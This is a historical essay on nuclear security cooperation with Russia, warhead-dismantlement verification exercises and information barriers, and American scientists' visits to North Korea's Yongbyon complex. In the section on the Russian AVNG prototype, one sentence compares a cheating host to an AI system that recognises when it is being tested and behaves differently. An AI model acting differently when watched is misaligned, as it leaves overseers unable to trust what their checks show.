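The 113 finished buildings held about 50 tonnes of material, or 7 per cent of the 650 tonnes at risk. More than 90 per cent of the material at risk was in the Russian weapons complex, where the Americans had made the least progress. The complex included Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, the laboratories where the friendships were oldest. At Arzamas-16 the American team could not find out which buildings had received the equipment it had paid for. Russian law treated the design and security of such buildings as state secrets. In September 1999 the Energy Department suspended new work at both laboratories and at four plants that assembled and dismantled warheads, because its teams did not have enough access.

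This counts against the view that trust between scientists was decisive, though it doesn't show that the scientists had stopped trusting each other. Il'kaev could vouch for Younger's team to his superiors, but he could not let them into a plutonium building on his own authority. The officials who could had never worked with the team on a generator experiment.

The Americans did better with the Russian Navy, although they had no comparable history with it. The Navy had been frightened by thefts such as one in 1993, when two sailors stole 4.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Murmansk shipyard. Scientists at the Kurchatov Institute, who already knew the Americans, introduced them to the Navy. The Americans kept their team to four people and, as Roth recounts, promised to keep the work secret from everyone outside the programme, including colleagues at their own laboratories. Fear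 of theft and a strict limit on visitors seem to have helped more here than years of joint physics had at Arzamas-16.

Some of the most useful protection needed hardly any trust. At the Mayak plutonium plant, the programme placed one-ton concrete blocks over trenches holding 15 tonnes of plutonium, enough for more than 1,800 bombs at 8 kilograms each. The blocks were too heavy for a thief to move quickly, no matter who was on guard.

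A year later, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) gave a much higher figure for Russia alone, 192 of 603 tonnes, or 32 per cent. Most of the increase came from counting 106 tonnes in buildings that had received only quick improvements, such as bricked-up windows and stronger locks. The other 86 tonnes were in buildings with finished systems. Russia's restrictions on access were still delaying work at 104 buildings containing hundreds of tonnes.

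The Energy Department's own reviewers judged that the new systems were reducing the risk of theft at 22 of the 30 sites they examined, but they relied on documents and meetings with the teams that had installed the systems. GAO's auditors visited nine sites, where they saw strengthened vaults and alarms but also found a gate to one nuclear building open and unguarded. The department had no system for checking whether the equipment continued to work after installation.

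The two governments reached a more liberal access agreement in September 2001, but GAO found in a 2003 audit that many sites were still closed and saw little reason to expect a change, according to Fox News' *Russia's Nukes May Be Vulnerable*. By the autumn of 2006 the Energy Department had spent about $1.3 billion on securing nuclear material sites in Russia and other countries. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) criticised the department for counting buildings as secure after only limited improvements, and noted that two sites with vast amounts of material remained closed. The report also recorded better security at 62 Russian warhead sites, and in 2011 GAO credited the programme with considerable progress.

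### Money and secrets

Russian scientists may have cooperated for American money rather than out of trust. Younger recalls that scientists at Arzamas-16 in 1992 were poor enough that a parent might be unable to buy insulin for a diabetic child. In August 1993 Belugin took him aside and told him that America had made many promises but sent no money, and that without help his laboratory would have to do something else. Senator Pete Domenici repeated the warning in the Senate as "You're driving us into the hands of the Chinese."

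Pavlovskii had insisted that his laboratory was not interested in welfare, and pride was certainly one of the Russians' motives for cooperating. Working with Los Alamos also gave them credibility when they asked their own government for funds. But the laboratories' programme probably moved faster because its money reached Russian workers. By the late 1990s the Energy Department was spending more than $100 million a year and still had no access to most of the weapons complex. From 1996 to 1999, the department's laboratories spent 57 per cent of the programme's funds in the United States, largely on American labour.

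Both sides also wanted information. Fowler said he enjoyed talking to Pavlovskii even though, or perhaps because, each was trying to get information out of the other. Hecker believed his conversations with Soviet scientists in Nevada in 1988 had been worth millions to American intelligence. Hugh Casey of Los Alamos said the United States mostly gave away technical knowledge in exchanges with the British, French and Japanese, but gained it in exchanges with the Russians. He was defending the programme against people who called it foreign aid, but a Russian security officer could have cited the same gain as a reason to end it.

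The security work would have given that officer more to worry about, because to protect a building properly, a team has to know what is in it and how a thief might get in, and a hostile government would want the same information. Russian refusals were therefore poor evidence of bad faith. Some Americans worried, in turn, that their money would help keep Russian bomb designers in business. Joe Pilat, a policy analyst at Los Alamos, told his colleagues that many Americans saw no national interest in healthy Russian weapons laboratories. He also thought the Russian bureaucracy was at least as responsible as the American one for the deadlock between the governments.

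People who gained money, knowledge or prestige from a partnership have reasons to remember it fondly, so their accounts need some discounting. But the gains also made the partnership easier to trust, because each side could see why the other would want it to continue.

### Why no stolen bomb proves little

The fullest account from participants is *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a two-volume collection edited by Hecker with testimony from more than 100 Americans and Russians. Its title comes from Lev Ryabev, a former Russian deputy minister, who said the two countries were "doomed to work on these things together" because nuclear problems were global and connected. The Russian contributors fill a gap left by the 1996 round table, and they too speak of trust, though the witnesses on both sides were judging their own work. Lab-to-Lab's *30th Anniversary of JVE* quotes Evgeny Avrorin of Chelyabinsk-70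 as saying that the 1988 experiment built trust step by step.

In the closing chapter, *Epilogue*, Hecker points out that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came true. Nobody stole a nuclear weapon, and Russia lost very little nuclear material. He gives much of the credit to cooperation between the laboratories and rejects the suggestion that the United States should have left Russia to cope alone.

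This record is good, but it is weak evidence for his explanation. Suppose that without cooperation there was a 5 per cent chance each year of somebody stealing a weapon, and that cooperation halved it. The chance of a decade with no theft would be 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, without cooperation, and 0.975^10, or about 78 per cent, with it. A decade with no theft would therefore be likely with or without cooperation.

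The number of stolen weapons is also the wrong measure of the laboratories' work, at least for the 1990s, because the laboratories began with loose plutonium and uranium. American officials believed at the time that the Russian military guarded its warheads better than other institutions guarded this material. In early 2000, about 93 per cent of the material was still in buildings without finished security systems, yet the feared catastrophe had not happened. Part of the reason must be the double fences around the closed cities and the patriotism of the people inside, in which Hecker had great faith.

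A commander would probably notice a missing warhead, but no one can detect a loss from a stock of nuclear material that was never counted. GAO observed in 1996 that the known thefts had come to light by chance rather than through accounting systems or border checks. One involved 2.72 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium that police seized in Prague in December 1994. Thieves may have taken more that was never found. American teams have had no access to the sites since cooperation ended in 2014, and GAO reported in 2020 that little specific information was available about their security.

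The changes at particular buildings are better evidence for the programme. When Hecker's team visited the Kurchatov Institute in June 1994, the guard at a reactor with a large stock of highly enriched uranium had no rifle, and some windows had no bars. By the following March, a reactor site there with about 80 kilograms of weapons-usable material had a new fence, intrusion sensors, cameras, a radiation detector at the entrance and a computerised inventory. The Americans could start there so quickly because Augustson and Mullen already had friends at the institute from years of work with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

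## Instruments that both sides could trust, 1996 to the present

Even a Russian bomb designer who completely trusted an American colleague could not let that colleague look inside a warhead, because secrecy laws in both countries forbade it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also forbade showing the inside of a warhead to a visitor from a country without nuclear weapons, since the nuclear powers had promised not to help such countries build a bomb.

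Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that arms treaties limited missiles, submarines and bombers, and dealt with warheads only indirectly, through agreed counting rules. But a government that wants to prove it is dismantling warheads has to let somebody confirm what is in a sealed container. A detector like the one the Americans took aboard the *Slava* in 1989 can do this, but the spectrum it records contains clues to the weapon's design.

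The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world, began working on the problem in 1996. Shea (2001) writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that they wanted a system for the agency to verify material that the two countries had released from their weapons programmes. Many of the agency's inspectors come from countries without nuclear weapons, so the United States and Russia could not show them raw measurements of anything secret.

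### From detector to green light

The three parties solved the problem with an information barrier, equipment that measures a secret object and shows only an agreed answer. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* (2002) describes a layout with the detectors and the computer that processes their readings inside the barrier, and the display, controls and power supply outside it, within the operator's reach.

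The answers concern a few agreed properties, or attributes, of the object. For plutonium the experts chose three. JAEA (2016), Japan's atomic energy agency, lists the order of the tests, and Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010) give the limits used in the Russian prototype in *AVNG System Demonstration*. A measurement goes like this:

1. The operator puts the sealed container into the measuring chamber and closes the doors. The equipment stands in a room shielded against radio signals.
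2. A germanium detector records the gamma-ray spectrum. If it includes the peaks of plutonium, the object passes the first test.
3. The computer uses the peaks to compare the amounts of plutonium-240 and plutonium-239. Weapons plutonium contains little plutonium-240, so the object passes the second test if the ratio is below 0.1.
4. A neutron counter measures the mass of plutonium-240 from the neutrons it gives off. The computer works out the total mass of plutonium, and the object passes the third test if this exceeds 2 kilograms.
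5. The computer sends three yes-or-no answers out through the barrier, and three lights show green or red.

The calculation in the fourth step is

total plutonium = mass of plutonium-240 / its share of the plutonium

One of the Russian test sources held 3.5 kilograms of plutonium, of which 6.6 per cent was plutonium-240. The neutron counter should measure about 231 grams of plutonium-240, and dividing that by 0.066 gives the total plutonium mass of 3,500 grams. The inspector sees a green light but not the plutonium-240 mass or percentage used in the calculation.

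A limit far below the true value reveals little about a weapon, but it also lets a cheating host remove a lot of plutonium. If a container should hold a hypothetical 5 kilograms, the host could take out more than half and still get a green light. The three tests also cannot distinguish a weapon part from any other large piece of weapons plutonium.

A different approach is to record the radiation pattern of one genuine warhead as a template and compare other objects with it. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York designed an early template system called CIVET. Its designers assumed that inspectors could take the first recording from a weapon mounted on a missile or aircraft, since a country is unlikely to arm its own forces with fakes. Because the template is secret, they proposed encrypting it with two keys, one for each side, so that neither could read or change it alone.

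### Who handles it last

A green light proves little by itself, because a bulb and a battery could produce one. Inspectors need assurance that the light reflects what is in the container (authentication), and the host needs assurance that the equipment will not leak secrets (certification).

In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) of Los Alamos explain that it is fairly easy to assure the inspectors that a machine measures correctly, or to assure the host that it does not leak secrets. Doing both is difficult because each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private. If the inspectors bring their own machine, the host will want to take it apart to look for a hidden memory chip or transmitter. Once the host has done that alone, the inspectors cannot be sure that the machine will not show green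 for an empty box, so they will want to examine it again, and then the host will too. After the machine has measured a secret object, the host will not let the inspectors take the machine home.

Whichever side loses this argument has to accept the other's work. The United States acted as the host when it demonstrated its own system to a Russian delegation. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the delegation chose one plutonium oxide sample for the Americans to measure again. The Russians could examine the equipment closely only after the Americans had shut it down.

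### A prototype at Sarov

The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, but the scientists carried on. Under a contract with the American laboratories, the weapons laboratory at Sarov, formerly Arzamas-16, built a machine called AVNG that performed the three plutonium tests. In its open mode, for material that was not secret, a monitor displayed the full measurements, while in its secure mode only the lights worked.

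The Russians demonstrated the machine over three days in June 2009. The American observers sat in a conference room in an unrestricted part of the site, and each afternoon they watched a video of the morning's work in the secure area where the machine stood. To check that the video was genuine, they handed over objects that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's recording. They also telephoned the secure area with requests, such as for the operators to smile and wave at the camera.

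The machine gave the right results. The 3.5-kilogram source produced three green lights, and the operators also tested a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The machine shut down safely when they opened a door during a secure measurement and when they cut the power.

The baggage tags established that the video was recent, but they could not show that the machine worked the same way in both modes. A cheating host would alter only the secure mode, and anyone checking an AI system that can recognise a test has the same worry. The Russians partly addressed this problem. The machine recognised unclassified containers by grooves in their sides, so on the third day the operators filled in the groove on one container and measured it again as if it were secret. The lights showed the correct result, although the operators already knew what was inside.

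The demonstration also left out the hardest cases, those near the limits, where a small error changes the answer. The Russians had made a fourth plutonium source with a mass and isotope ratio almost exactly at the two limits, but Kondratov and colleagues do not list it among the measurements.

Luke (2010) of Livermore, in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, credits frequent contact between the two countries' experts, who at first met twice a year and held monthly conference calls. The work took so long that many of the people involved were replaced, and Luke blames budgets and policymakers for part of the delay.

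Neither government ever used the machine for inspections, and by the time the prototype worked, there was no agreement under which to use it. Mayhew and colleagues, who include a former IAEA lawyer involved in the Trilateral talks, attribute the initiative's failure to a loss of political momentum and to unresolved questions about authentication and how to ensure material never returned to weapons.

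### Britain and Norway trade places

Britain and Norway began similar research in 2007, the first attempt by a nuclear power and a country without nuclear weapons to work together on warhead verification. They jointly designed an information barrier, and each country built one. The battery-powered device, made from ordinary commercial parts, took measurements with a germanium detector, showed a red or green light, and then erased the measurements.

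They tried it in Norway in June 2009, in an exercise that Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. To avoid spreading secrets, they swapped roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear power dismantling a bomb called Odin, and Britain sent the inspectors. The "bomb" contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

The inspectors used the barrier four times and got the expected answer each time. They reported high confidence that the object declared to be an Odin had gone through the whole dismantlement process. The two teams grew friendlier during the week, and the inspectors called Torland's cooperation exemplary.

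Yet the inspectors had not authenticated the host's equipment, and some seals had peeled off the painted walls. Hosts were sometimes so outnumbered that inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. The inspectors felt growing pressure to deliver what the two sides had agreed. Much of their confidence probably came from Torland's helpfulness, which a cheating host could imitate.

A second exercise, in Britain in December 2010, made this clearer. The British now played the host, with instructions to put security first and to answer requests without volunteering anything. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, reports that the Norwegian inspectors received no plans of the building and could not learn how the container was made. The two countries were as friendly as before, but the inspectors had less information, and they left unsure what the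 building was for and unable to rule out that the host might fool the detector.

The partners later adapted the barrier to measure plutonium and tested it on real samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, with European inspectors watching. They then modified it to improve its accuracy.

### Allies with few secrets from each other

A 1958 agreement lets Britain and the United States share warhead designs, so they could test equipment on real weapons without worrying about a leak. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), the American agency in charge of the weapons laboratories, published a joint account of the two countries' first 15 years of work together. In a series of trials, they found that no single measuring technique could confirm everything a host country might declare about an object.

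Trust between the teams was fragile. At the first exercise, held in 2002 at Burghfield, where Britain assembles its warheads, small issues grew into disagreement and mistrust before the teams began to compromise. During a return visit to the Pantex plant in the United States in 2006, the hosts gave scripted answers to protect secrets, and the visitors at first wondered whether they were talking to real staff.

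The largest exercise ran from July 2010 to December 2011. The Americans played Tachonia and the British played Avalonia, two nuclear powers negotiating a reduction treaty (Hauck and Russell, 2016, *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*). In November 2011 the Tachonians went to Burghfield to monitor the dismantlement of a mock warhead that contained real fissile material and imitation explosives.

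According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, which quotes the review, the teams disagreed over authentication. The monitors expected to check the equipment as they saw fit, without explaining themselves. The hosts wanted an equal part in the checks, because a careless check could make an honest country appear to be cheating. This "felt intrusive and controlling" to the monitors. When they refused, the hosts began to doubt that the monitors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

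Both sides had a reasonable case. They were allies acting as rivals, and no real warheads were at stake. More courtesy would have helped, but the teams also lacked a rule for who could check what.

### Choosing one machine out of ten

MacArthur and colleagues proposed a procedure for this in 2012. The two sides design the equipment together. The host builds several identical copies and checks them all for leaks. The inspectors then randomly choose one copy for the inspection and one or more others to take home and dismantle. The spares stay under seals from both sides. Both teams test the chosen copy in the host's building and then use it.

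This lets the host examine the machine last without being able to predict which copy the inspectors will choose. Suppose there are ten copies, the inspectors take three home, and they always find an alteration if there is one:

| Copies the host alters | Chance that an altered copy goes into use and the inspectors find none at home | Chance that the inspectors find an altered copy |
|---|---|---|
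| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 5 | 6% | 92% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |

The cheating host does best by altering two copies, and even then is four times as likely to be caught as to succeed. But the invented numbers make the method look more reliable than it is, because a fault in the joint design, or in a chip that both sides bought from the same supplier, would be in every copy and might go unnoticed.

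Designers therefore try to leave few places to hide anything. MacArthur and colleagues recommend simple, modular machines in which both sides fully understand every part, with enough documentation for an outsider to build a copy. CIVET ran openly available code on a simple processor for the same reason. Before the British–Norwegian barrier was used, inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and then examine the one taken out. After use, they could examine every module except the data processor, which had handled the secret readings and was also the most useful part to tamper with.

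Seals are meant to prevent the host from switching machines after the inspectors have chosen. In Norway the host supplied the seals, so the inspectors spread glue mixed with glitter on them. A random scatter of glitter is hard to reproduce. The inspectors photographed each seal and later flicked between the old and new pictures on a screen to spot any change.

The final test in the host's building is a weak point. A realistic test needs kilograms of plutonium, which belong to the host, and MacArthur and colleagues could not see how to put a test source into the machine without the host knowing which one it was. They also assumed that both governments were committed to the treaty, which is a serious gap because inspectors are there partly in case the host is not. They do note that in most treaties the host becomes the inspector on the next visit, which gives it a reason not to abuse its position.

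### An unsealed container at Jülich

Germany and France organised two larger exercises, both called NuDiVe, at a research centre in Jülich in 2019 and 2022. The University of Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* gives the fuller account of the second. Experts from 11 countries took part, and a small radioactive source stood in for plutonium. The teams stayed in separate hotels and ate at separate tables.

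The inspectors had better tools than their predecessors in Norway, including a camera that images gamma rays, a template system and an electronic seal with a loop of optical fibre. The procedure required the teams to seal the container of nuclear material in the room where the host had dismantled the warhead. The hosts mistakenly thought the seal would work only with a computer in another room, so the container went there unsealed. Nobody had searched that room for hidden material, and only one inspector was present while the hosts applied the seal. One of the two cameras failed for a few minutes. The seal's computer also failed, and nobody had declared its replacement authenticated.

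The inspectors concluded that they could not confirm the dismantlement, although the hosts were sure that no material could have gone missing. In the University of Hamburg's *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, the two teams' reports disagree about how the mistake happened. The hosts wrote that they had proposed moving the container and that the inspectors had agreed. The inspectors wrote that a host had instructed one of them to move it, though they accepted that their colleague should have refused.

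Two inspectors were watching when the camera failed, but their own team would not fully rely on them, since they might have been distracted, coerced or bribed. Earlier in the week, the hosts had offered an extra member of their team as a second observer. The inspectors had insisted on another inspector, because only an inspector could back up a colleague's account in a dispute.

That September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* presented the exercises as a success and did not mention the inspectors' verdict. The organisation helps lead the partnership behind the exercises. Its praise had some basis, since exercises are meant to expose mistakes, and the evaluators blamed many of the mistakes on poor preparation during the pandemic. But the inspectors in 2009 had reported high confidence even though they had not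 authenticated their equipment. The inspectors in 2022 had more and better instruments, yet reported no confidence. A team's stated confidence seems to depend heavily on how smoothly the week went and how strictly its members judged what they saw.

### What a person still has to vouch for

In a 2008 exercise at Burghfield, the British and Americans had no information barrier ready, so a physicist from Livermore manually did what it would have done. The physicist could do this because the 1958 agreement allowed Americans to see British warhead secrets. Russia and the United States had no such agreement, but a machine that both had examined could take the place of a person whom both trusted with their secrets.

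Ministers cannot read circuit diagrams, so they still need engineers to examine the machine. The inspecting side's engineer has to dismantle one of the copies and assure their government that it matches the design and that the design does what it should. The host's engineer has to assure the host government that the machine leaks nothing. Neither government has to believe the other side's expert, whereas the Americans had to believe Velikhov in 1986. But the engineers need some confidence in each other to reach that point. Luke thought joint design was nearly impossible unless each side believed that the other wanted the machine to exist.

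Witnesses also have to vouch that nobody switched the machine or opened the container between checks. Seals and cameras shorten the periods that depend on a witness's word, but at Jülich a gap of a few minutes was enough to make the inspection fail. In *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, Allen, Bowen and colleagues (2016) studied this remaining need for trust, assuming that secrecy will limit what inspectors can check.

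The hardest claim to check is that the first object was a real warhead. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialisation problem. Their inspectors could follow the Odin from room to room, but none of their measurements showed that it was an Odin. The host supplied papers with serial numbers and dates, but a host able to build a convincing fake could also forge its papers. An inspector who watched a crew remove the weapon from a missile on active duty could give better evidence of where it came from.

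## American scientists at Yongbyon, 2004–2010, and what became of their findings

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, visited North Korea in January 2004 without any instruments. When his hosts handed him a glass jar that they said contained plutonium, he judged it by its weight and its warmth through gloves. He made seven trips to North Korea by the end of 2010, four of them to the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. In 2004 and 2010, he reported from Yongbyon while international inspectors could not enter it.

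Yongbyon had a small reactor that produced little electricity but was good at making plutonium. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze the reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two light-water reactors, a common type of power reactor less suitable for making bomb material. IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the 8,000 used fuel rods, which held an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the other main route to a bomb. The deal collapsed, and that December North Korea expelled the inspectors. It then announced that it had extracted the plutonium from the rods, and nobody outside the country could tell whether this was true.

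### How Hecker got in

Hecker owed his first visit to John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist who had been going to North Korea since 1987. When North Korean officials hinted in 2003 that they might let Lewis see Yongbyon, he asked Hecker to come as his technical expert. Less than two weeks after the visit, Hecker told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the North Koreans would never have let him in without the trust Lewis had built up (*An Update on North Korean Nuclear Developments*, 2004).

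Hecker thought his hosts wanted independent confirmation because Washington seemed not to believe them. Kim Gye Gwan, a vice foreign minister, told the group that he would leave the conclusions to them and that this was why Hecker's presence was significant. But Kim also feared that if the visitors went home and said North Korea already had nuclear weapons, the United States might use that as a pretext to attack.

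Before the group arrived, Quinones (2004) gave a less flattering explanation for the invitation in *Private US Visit to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Research Center*. He read it as pressure on the Bush administration to resume the six-party talks, in which the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia were discussing the nuclear programme. Kim told the visitors that he wanted those talks to restart, so both explanations are probably right.

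U.S. officials listened to Hecker partly because they had no better source. It also helped that he was not quite a private visitor. He still worked at Los Alamos, the government had approved his travel, and two Senate staff members, one from each party, joined the tour. A U.S. Senate staff report on the trip relied on him for its findings from Yongbyon. He knew as much about plutonium as almost anyone and could explain it to people who knew nothing about it.

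Senator Joseph Biden was most impressed by Hecker's refusal to speculate, even when he could have made an educated guess. Hecker's written statement describes the site building by building, with what his hosts told him in italics and his own observations in ordinary type. A senator who distrusted North Korea could therefore rely on the observations alone.

That trust did not extend to Hecker's North Korean hosts. Senator Sam Brownback praised the testimony but said of any new nuclear deal, "We can't buy this dead horse twice."

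### A jar of metal

On 8 January 2004, Hecker first had to establish whether the fuel rods were still in their cooling pool. American specialists had spent years packing them into 400 steel canisters there, under IAEA seals and cameras. He looked into the water and saw that the locking plates were gone and many canisters were missing or open. Some were still closed, so he asked how he could know that those were empty. His hosts let him pick one at random and opened it under water, and it contained no rods.

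He concluded that the pool was effectively empty. The one canister he picked was weak evidence, because he would have had an even chance of picking an empty one if half of the closed canisters had still held fuel. The missing canisters were stronger evidence.

His hosts said they had moved the rods to the Radiochemical Laboratory and extracted the plutonium between mid-January and the end of June 2003. Through shielded windows, Hecker saw an industrial-scale plant in good repair, and the chief engineer answered his chemistry questions well. The North Korean figures were also consistent, since processing 50 tonnes of fuel at the stated rate of 375 kilograms of uranium a day would take about 133 days, within the five and a half months they claimed. But the plant was clean and idle, and Hecker could not tell when it had last run. The rods might have been stored elsewhere, though he thought this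 would have been dangerous and made little sense.

When he said he was not convinced, his hosts asked whether he would like to see the product. They brought a wooden box into a conference room. It held a jar of greenish powder, which they said was 150 grams of a plutonium compound, and a jar with a small metal funnel, which they said was 200 grams of plutonium left over from a casting.

Hecker had several clues that the metal was plutonium. The jar was heavy, and it was slightly warm in an unheated building, as plutonium would make it. The metal's dark, rough surface looked right for a recent casting. A radiation detector went off near the box. The funnel's dimensions, which he estimated by eye, give a volume of about 14 cubic centimetres, so 200 grams of metal would have a density of about 14 grams per cubic centimetre. His hosts had said 15 to 16, and lead's density is only 11.3. This check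 is rough because the hosts supplied the weight and Hecker guessed the thickness of the funnel's walls.

Hecker told the North Koreans he still could not say with certainty that the material was plutonium. Even if it was, he said, he could not tell whether it came from the 8,000 fuel rods or from plutonium made before inspections began in 1992. Ri Hong Sop, the director of Yongbyon, agreed at once and said Hecker would need to measure the ratio of americium to plutonium-241.

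Ri was correct. Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, and purifying the plutonium removes the americium, which restarts the clock. After *t* years the ratio is

americium / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14) − 1

In January 2004, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 would have been at most about 0.05 in metal purified in 2003, and about 0.8 in metal purified 12 years before the visit. A laboratory could easily have told the two apart, but Hecker had only gloves and a borrowed Geiger counter.

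### Why the plutonium was not a bomb

Back in Pyongyang, officials told Hecker that he had now seen their "deterrent". He replied that a deterrent requires at least the ability to make plutonium metal, build a nuclear device from it, and fit the device to a delivery system. He had seen good evidence of the first but none of the other two.

The officials asked whether he could not judge from the competence of the people he had met. He said no, because they had shown him reactor physics and chemical engineering, while a plutonium bomb also requires high explosives, extensive computation and more metallurgy. He asked to meet someone who worked on weapons. That evening his hosts told him there was not enough time to arrange it.

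Before leaving, he told Kim the conclusions he would report to his own government, so that nothing he said in Washington would come as a surprise. Kim seemed a little disappointed but asked him to report them without adding or subtracting anything.

Journalists were less careful with Hecker's words. RFE/RL (2004), the American-funded broadcaster, reported that he doubted his hosts could make a deterrent because they lacked the necessary elements. He had told the senators only that he could not judge. A reader of the news story might have concluded that North Korea was far from a bomb. North Korea tested one in October 2006, although Hecker thought the test was at best partly successful. He later wrote, without his earlier reservations, that the metal had come from the 8,000 rods and that North Korea had used their plutonium in the test.

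### Seals, cut pipes and a missing ten kilograms

Diplomacy had revived by the time Hecker next visited Yongbyon, in August 2007. The six countries had agreed on first steps that February, and North Korea had shut down the complex in July. Hecker confirmed the shutdown in a statement published by CISAC, the Stanford centre where he now worked. His confirmation added little, since IAEA staff were on the site the same week, installing more than 100 seals along with cameras and neutron detectors.

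Hecker learned more from the plutonium laboratories, which his hosts had left out of the 2004 tour. In *Technical considerations for DPRK's nuclear dismantlement*, Hecker (2007) describes them as very primitive. The rooms opened onto a corridor that led outdoors, and he saw no radiation monitors. He inferred that nobody had made weapon parts there. But the evidence was also worrying, because workers who needed so little equipment could set up a similar laboratory almost anywhere.

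Hecker's hosts also said that they could not dismantle Yongbyon irreversibly unless the United States provided a light-water reactor, according to *2007*, a page on the website for *Hinge Points*, his later book about the visits.

In February 2008 Hecker went back to look at what the diplomats called disablement, which meant making the plant harder, but not impossible, to restart. The North Koreans said they had finished 10 of the 12 steps on their list. Hecker (2008) confirms in *Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)* that they had done real work. He saw cut pipes lying beside the reactor, a gutted cooling tower and dismantled furnaces, and his hosts let him photograph the disabled equipment. The American government counted eight steps out of 11, mainly because its list was different and included disabling the unused fuel in storage, which North Korea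 had refused to do.

North Korean officials said they had removed 1,440 of the reactor's 8,000 fuel rods and had cut the pace from 80 a day to 30 because the other countries were late with promised oil and political concessions.

When the visitors also asked how much plutonium North Korea had, foreign ministry officials said they had separated 30 kilograms. Based on his earlier visits, Hecker estimated 40 to 50. The difference of at least 10 kilograms was enough for a bomb. Hecker called the lower figure plausible but said that outsiders could confirm it only with operating records, parts of the reactor and samples of waste. In 1992, IAEA scientists had compared isotopes in the waste with North Korea's declaration and found that it had understated its plutonium.

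Hecker concluded that the leadership had decided to stop making plutonium permanently, provided the other five countries kept their promises. He added that it was keeping the option to restart, since workers had stored every piece of equipment they removed. Cut pipes were poor evidence for this judgement about the leadership's intentions. North Korea expelled the inspectors and the American technicians in April 2009 and extracted the plutonium from the remaining rods. Each side could say that the other had broken its promises first, so nobody can tell whether Hecker had judged the leadership correctly.

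### Four years of answers about uranium

The Americans also asked about uranium enrichment on every visit. Hecker recorded the answers, most of them from Kim, in his 2007 slides and 2008 report.

| Date | What North Korean officials said about enrichment |
|---|---|
| January 2004 | They had no programme, no equipment and no trained people |
| August 2005 | They had no programme and had chosen the plutonium route |
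| March 2007 | They would deal with the matter when they declared their nuclear activities |
| August 2007 | Kim could not say whether they had a programme or not |
| February 2008 | The matter was settled, because Americans had examined the suspect equipment |

The suspect equipment was a set of aluminium tubes at a missile factory. North Korea had let American specialists inspect the tubes and take samples, and laboratories reportedly found traces of enriched uranium on them. When Hecker asked to see the factory, officials told him they would not let anyone in again. They also denied any nuclear dealings with Syria, where Israel had bombed a suspected reactor the previous September.

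Hecker never vouched for these denials. In 2004 he told the senators that he could not substantiate them. By 2008 he thought North Korea had very likely researched enrichment but was unlikely to have come close to commercial scale.

### Two thousand centrifuges

In April 2009, after the United Nations condemned its latest rocket launch, North Korea announced that it would build its own light-water reactor and make its fuel, which would require enriching uranium. Few foreigners took the announcement seriously. On 12 November 2010 Hecker returned to Yongbyon with Lewis and Robert Carlin, also of Stanford.

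The North Koreans first took them to a building site, where workers had begun a round concrete shell in a pit seven metres deep. The shell was 22 metres across and about one metre high. The chief engineer said it would house a reactor producing 100 megawatts of heat, which Hecker converted to 25 or 30 megawatts of electricity, and that the reactor would be running in 2012. Hecker thought the date much too optimistic, but he worried more about safety, because workers were pouring the shell in small sections from a small mixer.

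Next they went to a building that Hecker had last seen in February 2008, when it was a disabled fuel-rod workshop. They climbed polished granite steps to a control room and through its windows saw long rows of centrifuges on both sides. Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, calls the sight "stunning".

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the slightly lighter kind that sustains a chain reaction. Spinning drives more of the heavier atoms outwards, so the gas near the middle becomes very slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine achieves little, so engineers connect many in a cascade, where each stage passes its richer gas to the next. Reactor fuel usually contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent.

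Hecker could see the number of centrifuge rows, the rough size of the casings and a control room far more modern than anything else at Yongbyon. The chief process engineer, who said that his superiors had ordered him to show the plant, told him under persistent questioning that it held 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, with rotors made of an iron alloy. The engineer also said that North Koreans had manufactured the whole plant themselves, that workers had started building it in April 2009 and finished a few days before the visit, and that it was already making fuel for the new reactor.

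Hecker believed part of his hosts' account. He inferred from the rotor material that the machines were second-generation centrifuges, known as P-2s, which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had supplied to North Korea in small numbers around 2000. He did not believe the dates, because nobody starts from nothing and gets 2,000 centrifuges working in 18 months. Nor did he believe that North Korea had made the machines itself, because he doubted that it could make the special steel and bearings. He could not confirm that the machines were running, since his hosts hurried him past the screens, but nothing he saw ruled it out.

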